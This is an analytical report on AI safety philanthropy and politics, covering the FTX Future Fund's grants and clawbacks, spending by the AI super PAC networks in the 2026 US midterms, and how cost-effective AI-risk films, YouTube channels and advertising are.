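Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and loses 5% of its researchers each year. To reach 2,000 in five years, it has to add 200 a year and replace the people who leave, so it recruits 290 in the fifth year. In the sixth year it needs only 100 recruits to stay at 2,000. About two-thirds of the openings disappear, even though the field's funding has not fallen. If the field takes ten years instead, recruitment peaks at 195 and then drops by about half. The slower path is also cheaper. If adjustment costs rise with the square of each year's growth, adding 100 researchers a year for ten years costs half as much in total as adding 200 a year for five.

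The faster path provides more research early on, and over the ten years it yields 18,000 researcher-years against 15,500, or 16% more. This counts for little in Freeman and Van Reenen's model because the model leaves out any benefit of early research beyond ordinary discounting. They also accept that a sudden jump would be best if most of the costs were fixed and irreversible, but they doubt that research costs are like that.

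The early years may matter much more for AI safety than for medical research, because a method for controlling AI systems may be useless if it arrives after a disaster, while a cancer treatment that arrives five years late still saves lives. This weakens the case for gradual growth, but expanding so fast that newcomers have nobody to train them still wouldn't help.

### The Future Fund's first months

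The Future Fund tried to grow much faster than NIH. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its team of four planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could in principle spend up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, *Announcing the Future Fund*, 2022). It looked for projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI safety, preventing pandemics and other work to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

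The fund began with an open call that gave people three weeks to apply. It received over 1,700 applications and funded 69 of them for about $26 million, according to its June update (FTX Future Fund, 2022). The team had hoped that technology founders from outside its usual circles would propose new projects, but most of the promising applications came from people already in the field. Three weeks may have been too short for outsiders with full-time jobs. The call also took a lot of staff time, and the team estimated that its other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour.

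The team was more enthusiastic about regranting, which Manifund runs on a smaller scale today. According to FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), the programme began with 21 regrantors. It grew to more than 100 in April. Their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and by mid-June they had made 168 grants worth about $31 million. Staff screened the grants mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. One regrantor found a promising paper by a law student, Braden Leach, and recommended a grant for him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a job at a law firm.

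However, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, and 11 large grants accounted for $23 million of the $31 million. The team had not known about most of the projects, but once it had seen them, it would probably have been happy to fund about 80% of them by value without giving special weight to the regrantor's judgement. On that evidence, the regrantors were more useful for finding projects than for taking risks that the staff would have refused.

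Staff found another 25 grants themselves, worth $73 million, or more than half of the $132 million total. AI received only $20 million of that total. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) gives a higher total for 1 September, though it may count $50 million from regrantors twice. The fund had therefore passed its minimum for the year but was far short of $1 billion.

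These figures show that a small team can commit money quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that the grants were good. In June the team judged several of regranting's main results "too early to tell" and planned a proper review for October, the month before FTX collapsed.

### Unpaid grants and clawbacks

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The Future Fund's team resigned in the week of the bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they expressed regret that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023) noted that some researchers never received money they were counting on, while others tried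 to repay their grants before a court could order it.

Grantees who had already been paid were at risk too. US bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to recover, or "claw back", some of the payments the company made before it failed, including gifts. Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report* quotes a court-appointed examiner who found that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. The estate's lawyers started with the largest donations on a list of over 1,200 and considered the smallest not worth pursuing, but many people with grants under $50,000 still received demand letters.

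Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, repaid everything that FTX had given it in 2022. Its *EV updates* puts the payment at $26,786,503 and says that any part not funded by FTX came from donors who supported this use. Money that might have funded new work went to FTX's creditors instead.

In May 2024, the estate also sued the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, the estate wanted $4.9 million back and complained that the Center had ignored it for months. Lightcone says that it had spent almost all of its grant money before the collapse, and that the estate rejected its settlement offer without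 making a counteroffer.

For most grantees, the threat of new legal claims lasted two years. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, except for grantees who had agreed to extend it. Grantees outside the United States might still face claims under their own countries' laws. In Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a grantee who had received $33,000 and still had about a fifth of it decided that the remaining money should go to FTX's victims or to another charity, even though the law no longer required this.

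### How far this applies to shares in AI companies

Clawbacks are the part of the FTX story least likely to recur, because Anthropic's employees are giving away shares they own, whereas Bankman-Fried was giving away money taken from customers. A fall in the share price does not entitle anyone to take back a completed gift. The risk could return if donors borrowed heavily against their shares, gave the money away and then went bankrupt, so a charity should ask where a very large early gift comes from.

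Unpaid promises are a more serious concern. The Anthropic founders' pledges are revocable, so a charity that hires staff in expectation of that money is in much the same position as a Future Fund grantee waiting for the next instalment. Money in a donor-advised fund is safer because the donor can't take it back, but it can still lose most of its value if it stays in one company's stock.

Suppose a fund holds $10 billion in shares and spends $1 billion a year. If the shares lose 80% of their value, it has enough left for two years. If it had first sold $3 billion of shares and kept the cash, it would have $4.4 billion left, enough for more than four years. But if the shares double instead, the fund ends up with $17 billion rather than $20 billion. That seems a good trade for a field that depends on long careers.

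Waiting for a funder's shares to recover is a poor plan because grantees may need the money sooner. FTX owned shares in Anthropic, and by late 2023 its estate was reporting "significant appreciation" in their value, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Researchers had needed their grants a year earlier, in November 2022.

The NIH lesson about adjustment costs matters even more for AI safety, because spending may grow much faster than NIH's budget, which rose by about 14% a year. But donors can save in good years and tell grantees well in advance how much to expect, whereas Congress sets NIH's budget one year at a time. Safety researchers also have better alternatives than most postdocs had, since AI companies hire many of them. However, a crash in AI shares could reduce grants and hiring at those companies at the same time.

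Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a small amount to every research grant for a reserve to support researchers when funding levels off. An extra 10% on a three-year grant would cover between three and four months of work after it ended. That is long enough to apply elsewhere only if other funders decide quickly and have not lost their money in the same crash.

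## Election spending on AI in the 2026 US midterms

A political campaign can spend tens of millions of dollars in a few weeks because the television stations, pollsters and advertising firms it pays already exist, whereas research organisations need years to train the people they hire. Election spending on AI first reached that scale in the November 2026 congressional elections, in which Democrats won a majority in the House. According to NDTV Profit, Public First, an Anthropic-backed network that favours stricter rules, reported spending over $63 million. Its rival, Leading the Future, which wants lighter federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Leading the Future's backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

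### How the networks divide the work

Each network combines a nonprofit with several super PACs, whose election spending has no legal limit. Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its main super PAC passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports transfers of $10 million to each. The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, pays for issue advertising and doesn't have to name its donors. It also started another super PAC, Building the Future, in August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

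Public First, led by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, has a similar structure. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, funds Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and a bipartisan committee also called Public First. The party-specific committees let each network run advertisements in both parties' primaries.

The two sides disagree less than their advertisements suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both accept some safeguards and differ mainly on whether a federal standard should override state AI laws. Leading the Future wants one national framework. Public First has fought attempts to override state laws, though Carson would accept a federal law that dealt with the risks comprehensively.

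A smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, joined the stricter side in June. Two Democratic operatives founded it with about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees gave it more than $215,000.

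### What the published totals count

Press reports give very different totals for the same networks because some count money pledged, some count money received and others count only advertisements for or against federal candidates. The table draws on the sources above and three others. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gives that network's income. Citation Needed tracks official filings, and the figures used here stop before the general election. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* summarises an analysis by TechCrunch.

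| Network | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $140 million | Commitments the network announced | NDTV Profit |
| Leading the Future | $125 million | Its own figure for money raised in 2025 | CNBC |
| Leading the Future | $75.8 million | Money received by three of its super PACs | Citation Needed |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
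| Leading the Future | $27.4 million | Spending on primaries | UA.News |
| Public First | Over $80 million | Its own figure for money raised by the end of June 2026 | Axios |
| Public First | Over $63 million | Its own figure for spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| Public First | $20.8 million | Its super PACs' direct spending on federal races | Citation Needed |

Donors can back out of their commitments. Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but withdrew the second gift after OpenAI employees objected.

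Public First's $63 million is harder to trace. HR NEWS (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, puts the two networks' combined spending on primaries at $50.7 million. Subtracting Leading the Future's share leaves about $23 million for Public First. It had spent another $1.1 million on general-election races by 26 October and gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener in California. These sums come to about $27 million, less than half the total it reports. The rest may include late advertisements and public education by the nonprofit, so the two headline totals are a poor measure of which side bought more electoral support.

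### The New York primary

The most expensive fight was the 23 June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report serious misuse. Leading the Future named him its first target in November 2025. In *Alex Bores*, an article for The Nation, Bores quoted Leading the Future's founders as wanting to "make an example" of him.

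Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores in the Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler. Public First spent $15 million supporting him according to NDTV Profit, or about $13 million according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a total of $19 million for all the super PACs on the safety side. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, and had 35% to Lasher's 39% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

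Bores's defeat does not prove that the attacks worked. Lasher was the favourite, with endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him. The safety groups spent $19 million, against about $18 million in opposing outside money, most of which had nothing to do with AI. Because the two sides spent similar amounts, it is hard to tell from the result what either would have achieved alone.

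Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supports stricter rules, argues that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened. But Bores also had months of campaigning and millions of dollars in supportive advertising to make him better known. The attacks may have attracted donors and press coverage but also cost him votes.

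The effect on policy was smaller still. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and said after his victory that he would not take his cues from either AI company. Leading the Future supported the final, weaker version of the act and opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a tougher one. Lasher would probably cast similar votes to Bores, so for a safety donor, a Bores victory would have mattered mainly because of his technical knowledge and the signal it sent to other politicians.

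### Wiener, Rutinel and Graham

Public First did help elect two other candidates who had written state AI laws. Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and a narrower transparency law that Newsom signed in 2025. He ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was almost certain to win, so outside money could only influence which Democrat won. He brings expertise that few members of Congress have, but he was already a prominent state senator with a strong local base.

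Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law, won the state's competitive 8th district, which a Republican had taken by less than one percentage point in 2024. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that he made AI regulation central to his campaign. A small effect from spending could have decided a race as close as the one in 2024, but the national swing towards Democrats in 2026 probably made the money less important.

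The same swing hurt Leading the Future in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future spent a combined $4.8 million supporting Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to Democrat Annie Andrews in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Lower figures for the race may omit some spending by one or both committees. Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you", but one defeat in a year when Democrats won across the country isn't enough to show that, and the advertisements may have narrowed the margin.

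### Why the win rates do not measure effect

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and 10 of them (59%) won their elections. Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 (85%) had won when two of its races were still uncalled. These win rates mostly reflect which candidates each network chose.

Leading the Future gave much of its support to candidates who were likely to win anyway. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) describes its support for frontrunners in Senate primaries in Louisiana and Oklahoma, both solidly Republican states. The super PAC also backed many incumbents, who rarely lose. Its riskier choices did badly. Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina each received more than $500,000 and lost.

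A fair test would compare the number of winners with the number expected without the money. If p<sub>i</sub> is candidate i's chance of winning without help, then

estimated effect = actual wins − Σp<sub>i</sub>

Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance. It should expect about 41 wins (38 + 3.2) even if its money does nothing. If the money raises every candidate's chance by three percentage points, the network gains 1.4 extra wins on average. The total typically varies by about two wins through luck alone, so nobody could detect the effect from one election, even if they knew all the original chances exactly. National swings also shift many races together, which makes the total vary even more.

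In early July, CNBC found that Public First's candidates had won 10 of 11 primaries, all but Bores's. By November the network's win rate had fallen to 59%, because more of its candidates had faced opponents from the other party. UA.News reports that several of the Republicans it backed lost, while its Democrats did better. Holzman's *Renewables Super PAC Takes a Victory Lap* reports that a super PAC supporting renewable energy claimed 12 or 13 wins in 18 races after targeting Republicans in the same election year, which favored Democrats.

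Even a candidate who wins because of a network's money may not support its policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later backed state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose.

### What experiments find about campaign money

Randomised experiments avoid most of these problems, because chance decides which voters receive a message. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments in a 2018 paper. Their best estimate was that canvassing, phone calls and mail had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Some early contact did change opinions, but the effect faded before election day. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and campaign contact seldom changes that.

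Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested campaign advertisements in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Some participants watched a car insurance advertisement instead, for comparison. On average, the campaign advertisements changed opinions of the candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish reliably from zero. The effects differed little by who paid for the advertisement or whether it was positive or negative.

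Presidential candidates are unusually well known, however. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared television advertising with election results from 2000 to 2018 and found much larger effects in races for lower offices. Broockman and Kalla found that, in 2020, information about Joe Biden changed more minds than information about Trump, whom voters already knew well. In their review, Kalla and Broockman found that persuasion can work in primaries, where voters can't choose by party.

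This fits how the networks spent their money. The Intercept found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future said it considered primaries more effective for making candidates known and shaping their views on AI. In a primary decided by 3,000 votes, about 1,500 voters changing sides could reverse the result, and $8 million from a network would come to more than $5,000 for each of them.

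Some November contests in California work like primaries, because the top two candidates from the first round can belong to the same party. Guardrails Alliance spent heavily against Jimmy Gomez, a sitting Democrat, and put $300,000 into supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, the Democrat who defeated him. The experiments make it more plausible that spending had an effect there than in South Carolina, but they can't show that this money decided the race.

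Returns should still fall quickly within each contest. The first $500,000 may introduce an unknown candidate to the district, but the fifteenth million mostly reaches people who have already seen the ads. Bores accounted for more than 60% of the direct spending that Citation Needed recorded for Public First before the general election. The network could probably have gained more votes in Congress by spreading that money over several primaries, unless defending him mattered for other reasons.

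### Deterrence and the example of Fairshake

Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the networks are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Legislators may drop a bill if they expect its sponsor to face millions of dollars in attacks. The money can then influence Congress even if it changes few votes in the race where it is spent.

Leading the Future copied the method of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and hired a former Fairshake spokesman, Josh Vlasto, as one of its leaders. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary and about $40 million to defeat Ohio senator Sherrod Brown. Its advertisements generally didn't mention cryptocurrency. The following year Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, with the votes of 18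 Democratic senators. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes Leading the Future's plan to discuss issues such as immigration and the economy, even if that meant never mentioning AI.

Fairshake's example is suggestive, but Republicans also won the White House and both chambers in 2024, and many of them already favoured the industry. The threat has not proved permanent, since Brown was elected to the Senate again in 2026 even though Fairshake spent another $166 million that year.

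If a network has $125 million and needs $8 million to seriously threaten one legislator, it can target about 15 people, fewer than 3% of Congress. Ordinary supporters of a bill have little to fear, but its lead sponsor may be almost certain to face an attack. Deterrence is therefore most effective against the first few people who take up an issue.

A defensive network can reduce that danger by promising to help anyone the industry attacks. Carson says that "no elected official will stand alone" after backing AI safeguards. If politicians believe the promise and opponents decide not to attack, most of the money can remain unspent. Public First's support for Bores may have made the promise more believable, even though he lost.

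Evidence from 2026 suggests that politicians are harder to deter on AI than they were on cryptocurrency, because yielding to the AI industry risks angering voters. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate seat after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Lasher kept his position too. But nobody can count the bills that legislators were too worried to introduce, and Bores wrote that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive races to avoid the subject of AI.

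Blocking a federal law is also easier than passing one. A bill must get through both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto. This helps Leading the Future when it opposes new federal safety duties. Public First has the same advantage on state laws, because it only has to stop Congress from overriding them. Republicans have tried several times to pass such an override and failed.

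### Lobbying between elections

Lobbying influences the details of laws even in years without an election. Lobbyists suggest wording, explain technical problems to staff and follow a bill through committees. Even a sympathetic new member such as Wiener will need draft bills, allies and expert advice.

The Counterfactual, a blog that argues for much more political spending on AI safety, says that the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025. The CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, spent $310,000. These are the latest full-year figures. The ratio of about 340 to 1 exaggerates the difference between the two sides because it compares an entire industry with one group, and other safety groups also lobby. Companies report one total for all the subjects they lobby on, so any figure for AI depends on how much of that total one attributes to it. Anthropic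 sometimes lobbies for stricter rules.

AI safety donors appear to have spent far less on lobbying than on elections. Public First's reported $63 million is about 200 times what the CAIS Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025. A donor could increase the fund's lobbying budget tenfold for about $3 million a year.

The evidence that lobbying works is mixed. The Counterfactual notes that Nvidia spent about $5 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024, and that the Trump administration then weakened controls on chip exports. Nvidia had many other ways to influence that decision, so the sequence doesn't prove that lobbying caused it.

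An experiment by Kalla and Broockman suggests that lobbying and campaign money can reinforce each other. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, and told only a randomly chosen group of offices that these people were donors. Those offices were three to four times as likely to offer a meeting with a senior official, such as the member of Congress or the chief of staff. A meeting gives a lobbyist a chance to make the case, though it doesn't guarantee a vote.

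### Objections and replies

Election money may turn the public against the cause it is meant to help. Lasher's supporters cheered a winner who dismissed both AI networks, and a safety group backed by an AI company easily attracts suspicion. Public First can reply that voters largely agree with its aims, so an attack that draws attention to AI may help it. That advantage depends on public opinion not changing. It also gives Public First a reason to support candidates with real local backing, rather than making an AI company's money the main story of their campaigns.

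Partisanship is a more lasting danger. By Citation Needed's count before the general election, 75% of Public First's direct spending supported Democrats and 23% supported Republicans. Much of the imbalance comes from its spending on Bores. If AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, it may gain quickly in a good Democratic year and then stall in the Senate or lose ground when Republicans return to power. The network's main defence against this is its Republican arm, which helped Utah congresswoman Celeste Maloy, the sponsor of legislation on AI-related nuclear risks. But supporting Republicans only helps if they care about safety. A reader responding to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* accused Public First of backing some who had made no real commitment to it.

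Public First also depends heavily on Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) says it has given Public First Action $40 million. That is at most 40% of the network's funding, which totals at least $100 million. Scripps News describes it as half of $80 million, but Public First announced that total before Anthropic's second $20 million arrived in July. Anthropic says none of its money may be used to influence elections. This restriction matters legally but has less effect in practice, because Anthropic's money can pay for education and free other donations for campaigns.

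Transformer adds that the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs by spring without naming the donors. One named donor, AI policy researcher Michael Cohen, called the arrangement "pretty standard". It is standard, but it is a poor fit for a group that demands transparency from AI companies. Donors can avoid the problem by giving directly to the super PACs, which must name them. Leading the Future discloses more about its donors, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports a complaint that two Leading the Future committees used a pair of Delaware companies to conceal whom they were paying.

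Finally, safety donors could start an arms race with richer opponents. Suppose influence depends on each side's share of the total. At $63 million to Leading the Future's $54 million, Public First has 54%. Another $50 million would raise its share to 68%, but if Leading the Future matched the increase, the two sides would have spent another $100 million and Public First's share would be 52%. Opponents could easily afford more, since Meta alone announced $65 million for state elections.

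The richer side did not keep raising its spending in 2026. Brockman cancelled half of his planned support, and Ron Conway, another large donor, said he would not give again. Safety donors also don't need to match every dollar the richer side spends if they concentrate on early primaries, state races and candidates under attack.

The number of good candidates may limit Public First more than money does. In July, Carson planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms, but the network eventually backed 17 congressional candidates. Spending $1 million on each of 60 candidates would total less than Public First reports spending this year. A donor who wants to spend more than that on elections will have to help recruit candidates long before the 2028 primaries begin.

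## Films, videos and advertising about AI risk

Charitable money, including Anthropic's matching shares, can fund films and advertising about AI risk, but not election spending. The main legal restriction is that advertisements urging the public to support a particular bill count as lobbying. Media campaigns can use large sums as quickly as election campaigns can, but finding out what the audience does afterwards is much harder.

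### The AI Doc in cinemas and on Netflix

The Counterfactual calls *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* AI safety's biggest media project so far. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, co-directed the film and appears in it as a father-to-be asking experts what AI will do to his child's world. It opened in 786 US cinemas on 27 March 2026. It had taken $1,271,825 in the US after two weeks, according to The Numbers' box-office record. The Counterfactual gives the US total as $713,480, or about 64,000 tickets, but that was the figure after four days. At the same ticket price, the two-week takings equal about 114,000 tickets, or one for every 3,000 Americans.

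Most viewers probably saw the film at home. It became available to rent on 14 April and reached the streaming service Peacock on 15 May, according to When To Stream's *THE AI DOC Gets Peacock Streaming Premiere Date* (2026). Moore (2026) reported in *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’ Sets September Netflix Release* that it would follow on Netflix in the United States on 15 September. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit whose founders appear in the film, wrote in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now see it. The number who have watched it and the film's budget don't appear to be public, so the cost per viewer is unknown. Netflix publishes viewing hours twice a year, and its report on the second half of 2026 may give a first indication of the film's audience there.

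*The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about social media, also premiered at the Sundance festival in January and reached Netflix in September. But Netflix was its main launch, with a worldwide release and a place on subscribers' home screens while the publicity was fresh. *The AI Doc* reached Netflix almost six months after it opened in cinemas. The Counterfactual puts the audience for *The Social Dilemma* at 100 million households. Netflix at the time counted any household that watched for two minutes, so if the 100 million figure uses the same measure, many of those households may have seen very little of the film.

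Even so, distribution matters far more than ticket sales. Suppose The AI Doc cost $5 million. Its cinema audience watched about 12 million minutes, or 2.4 minutes per dollar. If two million households later streamed half of the film, they watched another 104 million minutes, or about 21 per dollar. A funder would therefore be wise to arrange the streaming release before paying for filming, though no donor can make Netflix promote a film.

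A large audience doesn't guarantee a law, either. Almost four years after *The Social Dilemma*, the US Senate passed a bill on children's safety online, but the House did not vote on it that year. The Counterfactual's more hopeful precedent is *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war that about 100 million Americans watched. President Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before the film, so its influence is hard to isolate. If it did change policy, its effect on Reagan may have mattered more than its effect on the public.

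### What a dollar buys on YouTube

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to allow for such differences between viewers. Marcus Abramovitch is a Manifund regrantor, and Manifund has funded some of the videos they assessed. They measure a channel's output in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × Q<sub>a</sub> × Q<sub>f</sub> × Q<sub>m</sub>

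Q<sub>a</sub> is the importance of the audience. The average person scores 1, most audiences score between 1 and 10, and an audience of only the US president might score a billion. Q<sub>f</sub> is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, an early and well-known AI safety YouTuber. Q<sub>m</sub> runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the funder wants people to hear. Dividing the total by the channel's cost, including the creator's time and minus any revenue, gives minutes per dollar.

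By this measure, good channels produce 150–300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Channels that earn their own income and well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes do best, while long podcasts and very short clips do worse.

For Miles's channel, for example, Abramovitch and Chen assume a cost of $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million in total, because he received about $300,000 over three years from one fund. They estimate that people watched a third of each video on average, which gives 31.6 million minutes, or about 32 per dollar. YouTube advertising costs about three cents for 15 seconds, or eight minutes per dollar, so Miles gets roughly four times as much viewing time for the money. They then multiply his 32 minutes by an audience score of 12, which gives about 380. They chose that score largely because people in AI safety usually named him first when asked about such channels, and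 some said he had influenced their careers.

The underlying data are weak too. One creator of short videos replied that the study had counted only about a tenth of his viewing time and three times his cost. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 to 389. He also pointed out that the study had credited a podcast with 17 million views when most of them belonged to other videos on the same channel. The study assumed that podcasts held viewers for 33% of their length, but his most popular ones held them for about 12%. Some podcasts also buy views through advertising, which makes them look more popular than they are.

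Abramovitch and Chen acknowledge that they measured average cost-effectiveness, which can be very different from marginal impact. Mox plans a paid three-month fellowship for 20 new video creators and justifies it with an estimate of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. That figure comes from existing channels, which have already found an audience, whereas many beginners never will.

The largest gap in the evidence is what viewers do after watching. A commenter, lucia, objected that the study measures consumption rather than change in the world. It doesn't measure whether viewers come to believe that AI is dangerous, care enough to contact a legislator, or help persuade that legislator to support a useful law. If Miles's 31.6 million minutes represent three million viewings and one in 1,000 leads to a message to Congress, the channel has produced 3,000 messages at about $330 each. If the rate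 is one in 100,000, it has produced 30. A channel like his may matter more for recruiting researchers, which surveys of people entering the field could measure.

### Anti-smoking advertising as a precedent

The best evidence that mass advertising can change behaviour comes from public health. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched "Tips From Former Smokers", in which people described their amputations, throat cancer and other harms from smoking. Viewers could call a free telephone line for help quitting. The first campaign ran for 12 weeks and cost about $50 million.

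In *Effect of the first federally funded US antismoking national media campaign*, McAfee, Davis and colleagues (2013) surveyed about 3,000 smokers before and after the campaign. The share who had tried to quit in the previous three months rose from 31.1% to 34.8%. Nationally, that would be about 1.6 million more smokers trying to quit, of whom about 220,000 were not smoking when the campaign ended. The researchers expected at least 100,000 to quit for good. Because the advertisements ran nationwide, the study could not compare these smokers with a group that had not been exposed, and something else could have caused part of the rise.

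In 2013, the CDC showed extra anti-smoking advertisements in randomly chosen media markets, where 38.5% of smokers tried to quit, against 34.9% elsewhere. Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues (2020) linked the amount of advertising in each area to smokers' later behaviour, and estimated that the campaign led about a million people to quit for at least six months between 2012 and 2018. The CDC's figures of about 129,000 early deaths prevented, at $3,800 each, imply that it spent roughly $490 million over those seven years, or about $490 for each of those people.

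In a typical year, well under 1% of American smokers quit because of the campaign. It was still excellent value, because each person who quits gains years of life even if nobody else does. Researchers can ask thousands of smokers whether they quit, compare places with more and less advertising, and use decades of medical data to work out how many lives were saved.

An AI law is a single outcome for the whole country, and it may pass or fail for reasons unrelated to advertising. Ten thousand calls to Congress may achieve nothing until the next thousand persuade a committee chair. Opponents can also run their own campaigns or weaken the bill after the public stops paying attention. Even if the law passes, nobody can directly count the disasters it prevented.

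The earlier steps are easier to measure. A campaign could advertise in a randomly chosen half of the roughly 200 US media markets, then compare how many people in each group call Congress or rank AI among their main concerns. A survey of 10,000 people in each group could detect a difference of two or three percentage points. This would measure some of what the YouTube study didn't, though it couldn't show whether the calls led to good policy.

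### Raising importance rather than agreement

The Counterfactual argues that such campaigns should aim to make voters care more about AI, or in political scientists' terms, to raise its salience. It cites 73% support among Americans for safety mandates, but a legislator can safely ignore an opinion that decides no votes. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper gives a related reason to raise salience in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), where he argues that companies get their way most easily when the public isn't watching. If he is right, public attention weakens industry lobbying even when nobody changes their mind.

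The Counterfactual's main evidence is Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026), a March survey of 3,429 registered voters. Respondents saw pairs of issues from a list of 30 and chose which mattered more to their vote. AI won 24% of its comparisons, and only acceptance of gay and transgender people ranked lower. The cost of living won 84%.

By November, AI looked much more important in some polls. In Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, an NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Other polls still placed the subject near the bottom, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Much of the disagreement comes from the questions:

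| Poll | What voters chose or rated | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, March | The more important of two issues, from a list of 30 | AI won 24% of comparisons | Yale Youth Poll |
| NBC, October | The single most important issue facing the country | AI data centres, 3% | Reason |
| NBC exit poll, November | How much data centres affected their vote for Congress | Crucial 23%, major 33% | Nazzaro and Frazin |
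| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | AI, 1% | Mills |

A voter can call many things a major factor but name only one top issue. The figures are compatible if data centres mattered to many people mainly as part of a wider complaint about prices, and they can't be read as a rise from 24% to 56%. Reason argues that even 3% is a big change from 2024, when almost nobody would have named data centres. That seems right, and 3% could be enough to decide a very close race. But those voters would have to be willing to switch parties, and most people who opposed data centres already leaned towards the Democrats.

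### Campaigns, data centres and incidents

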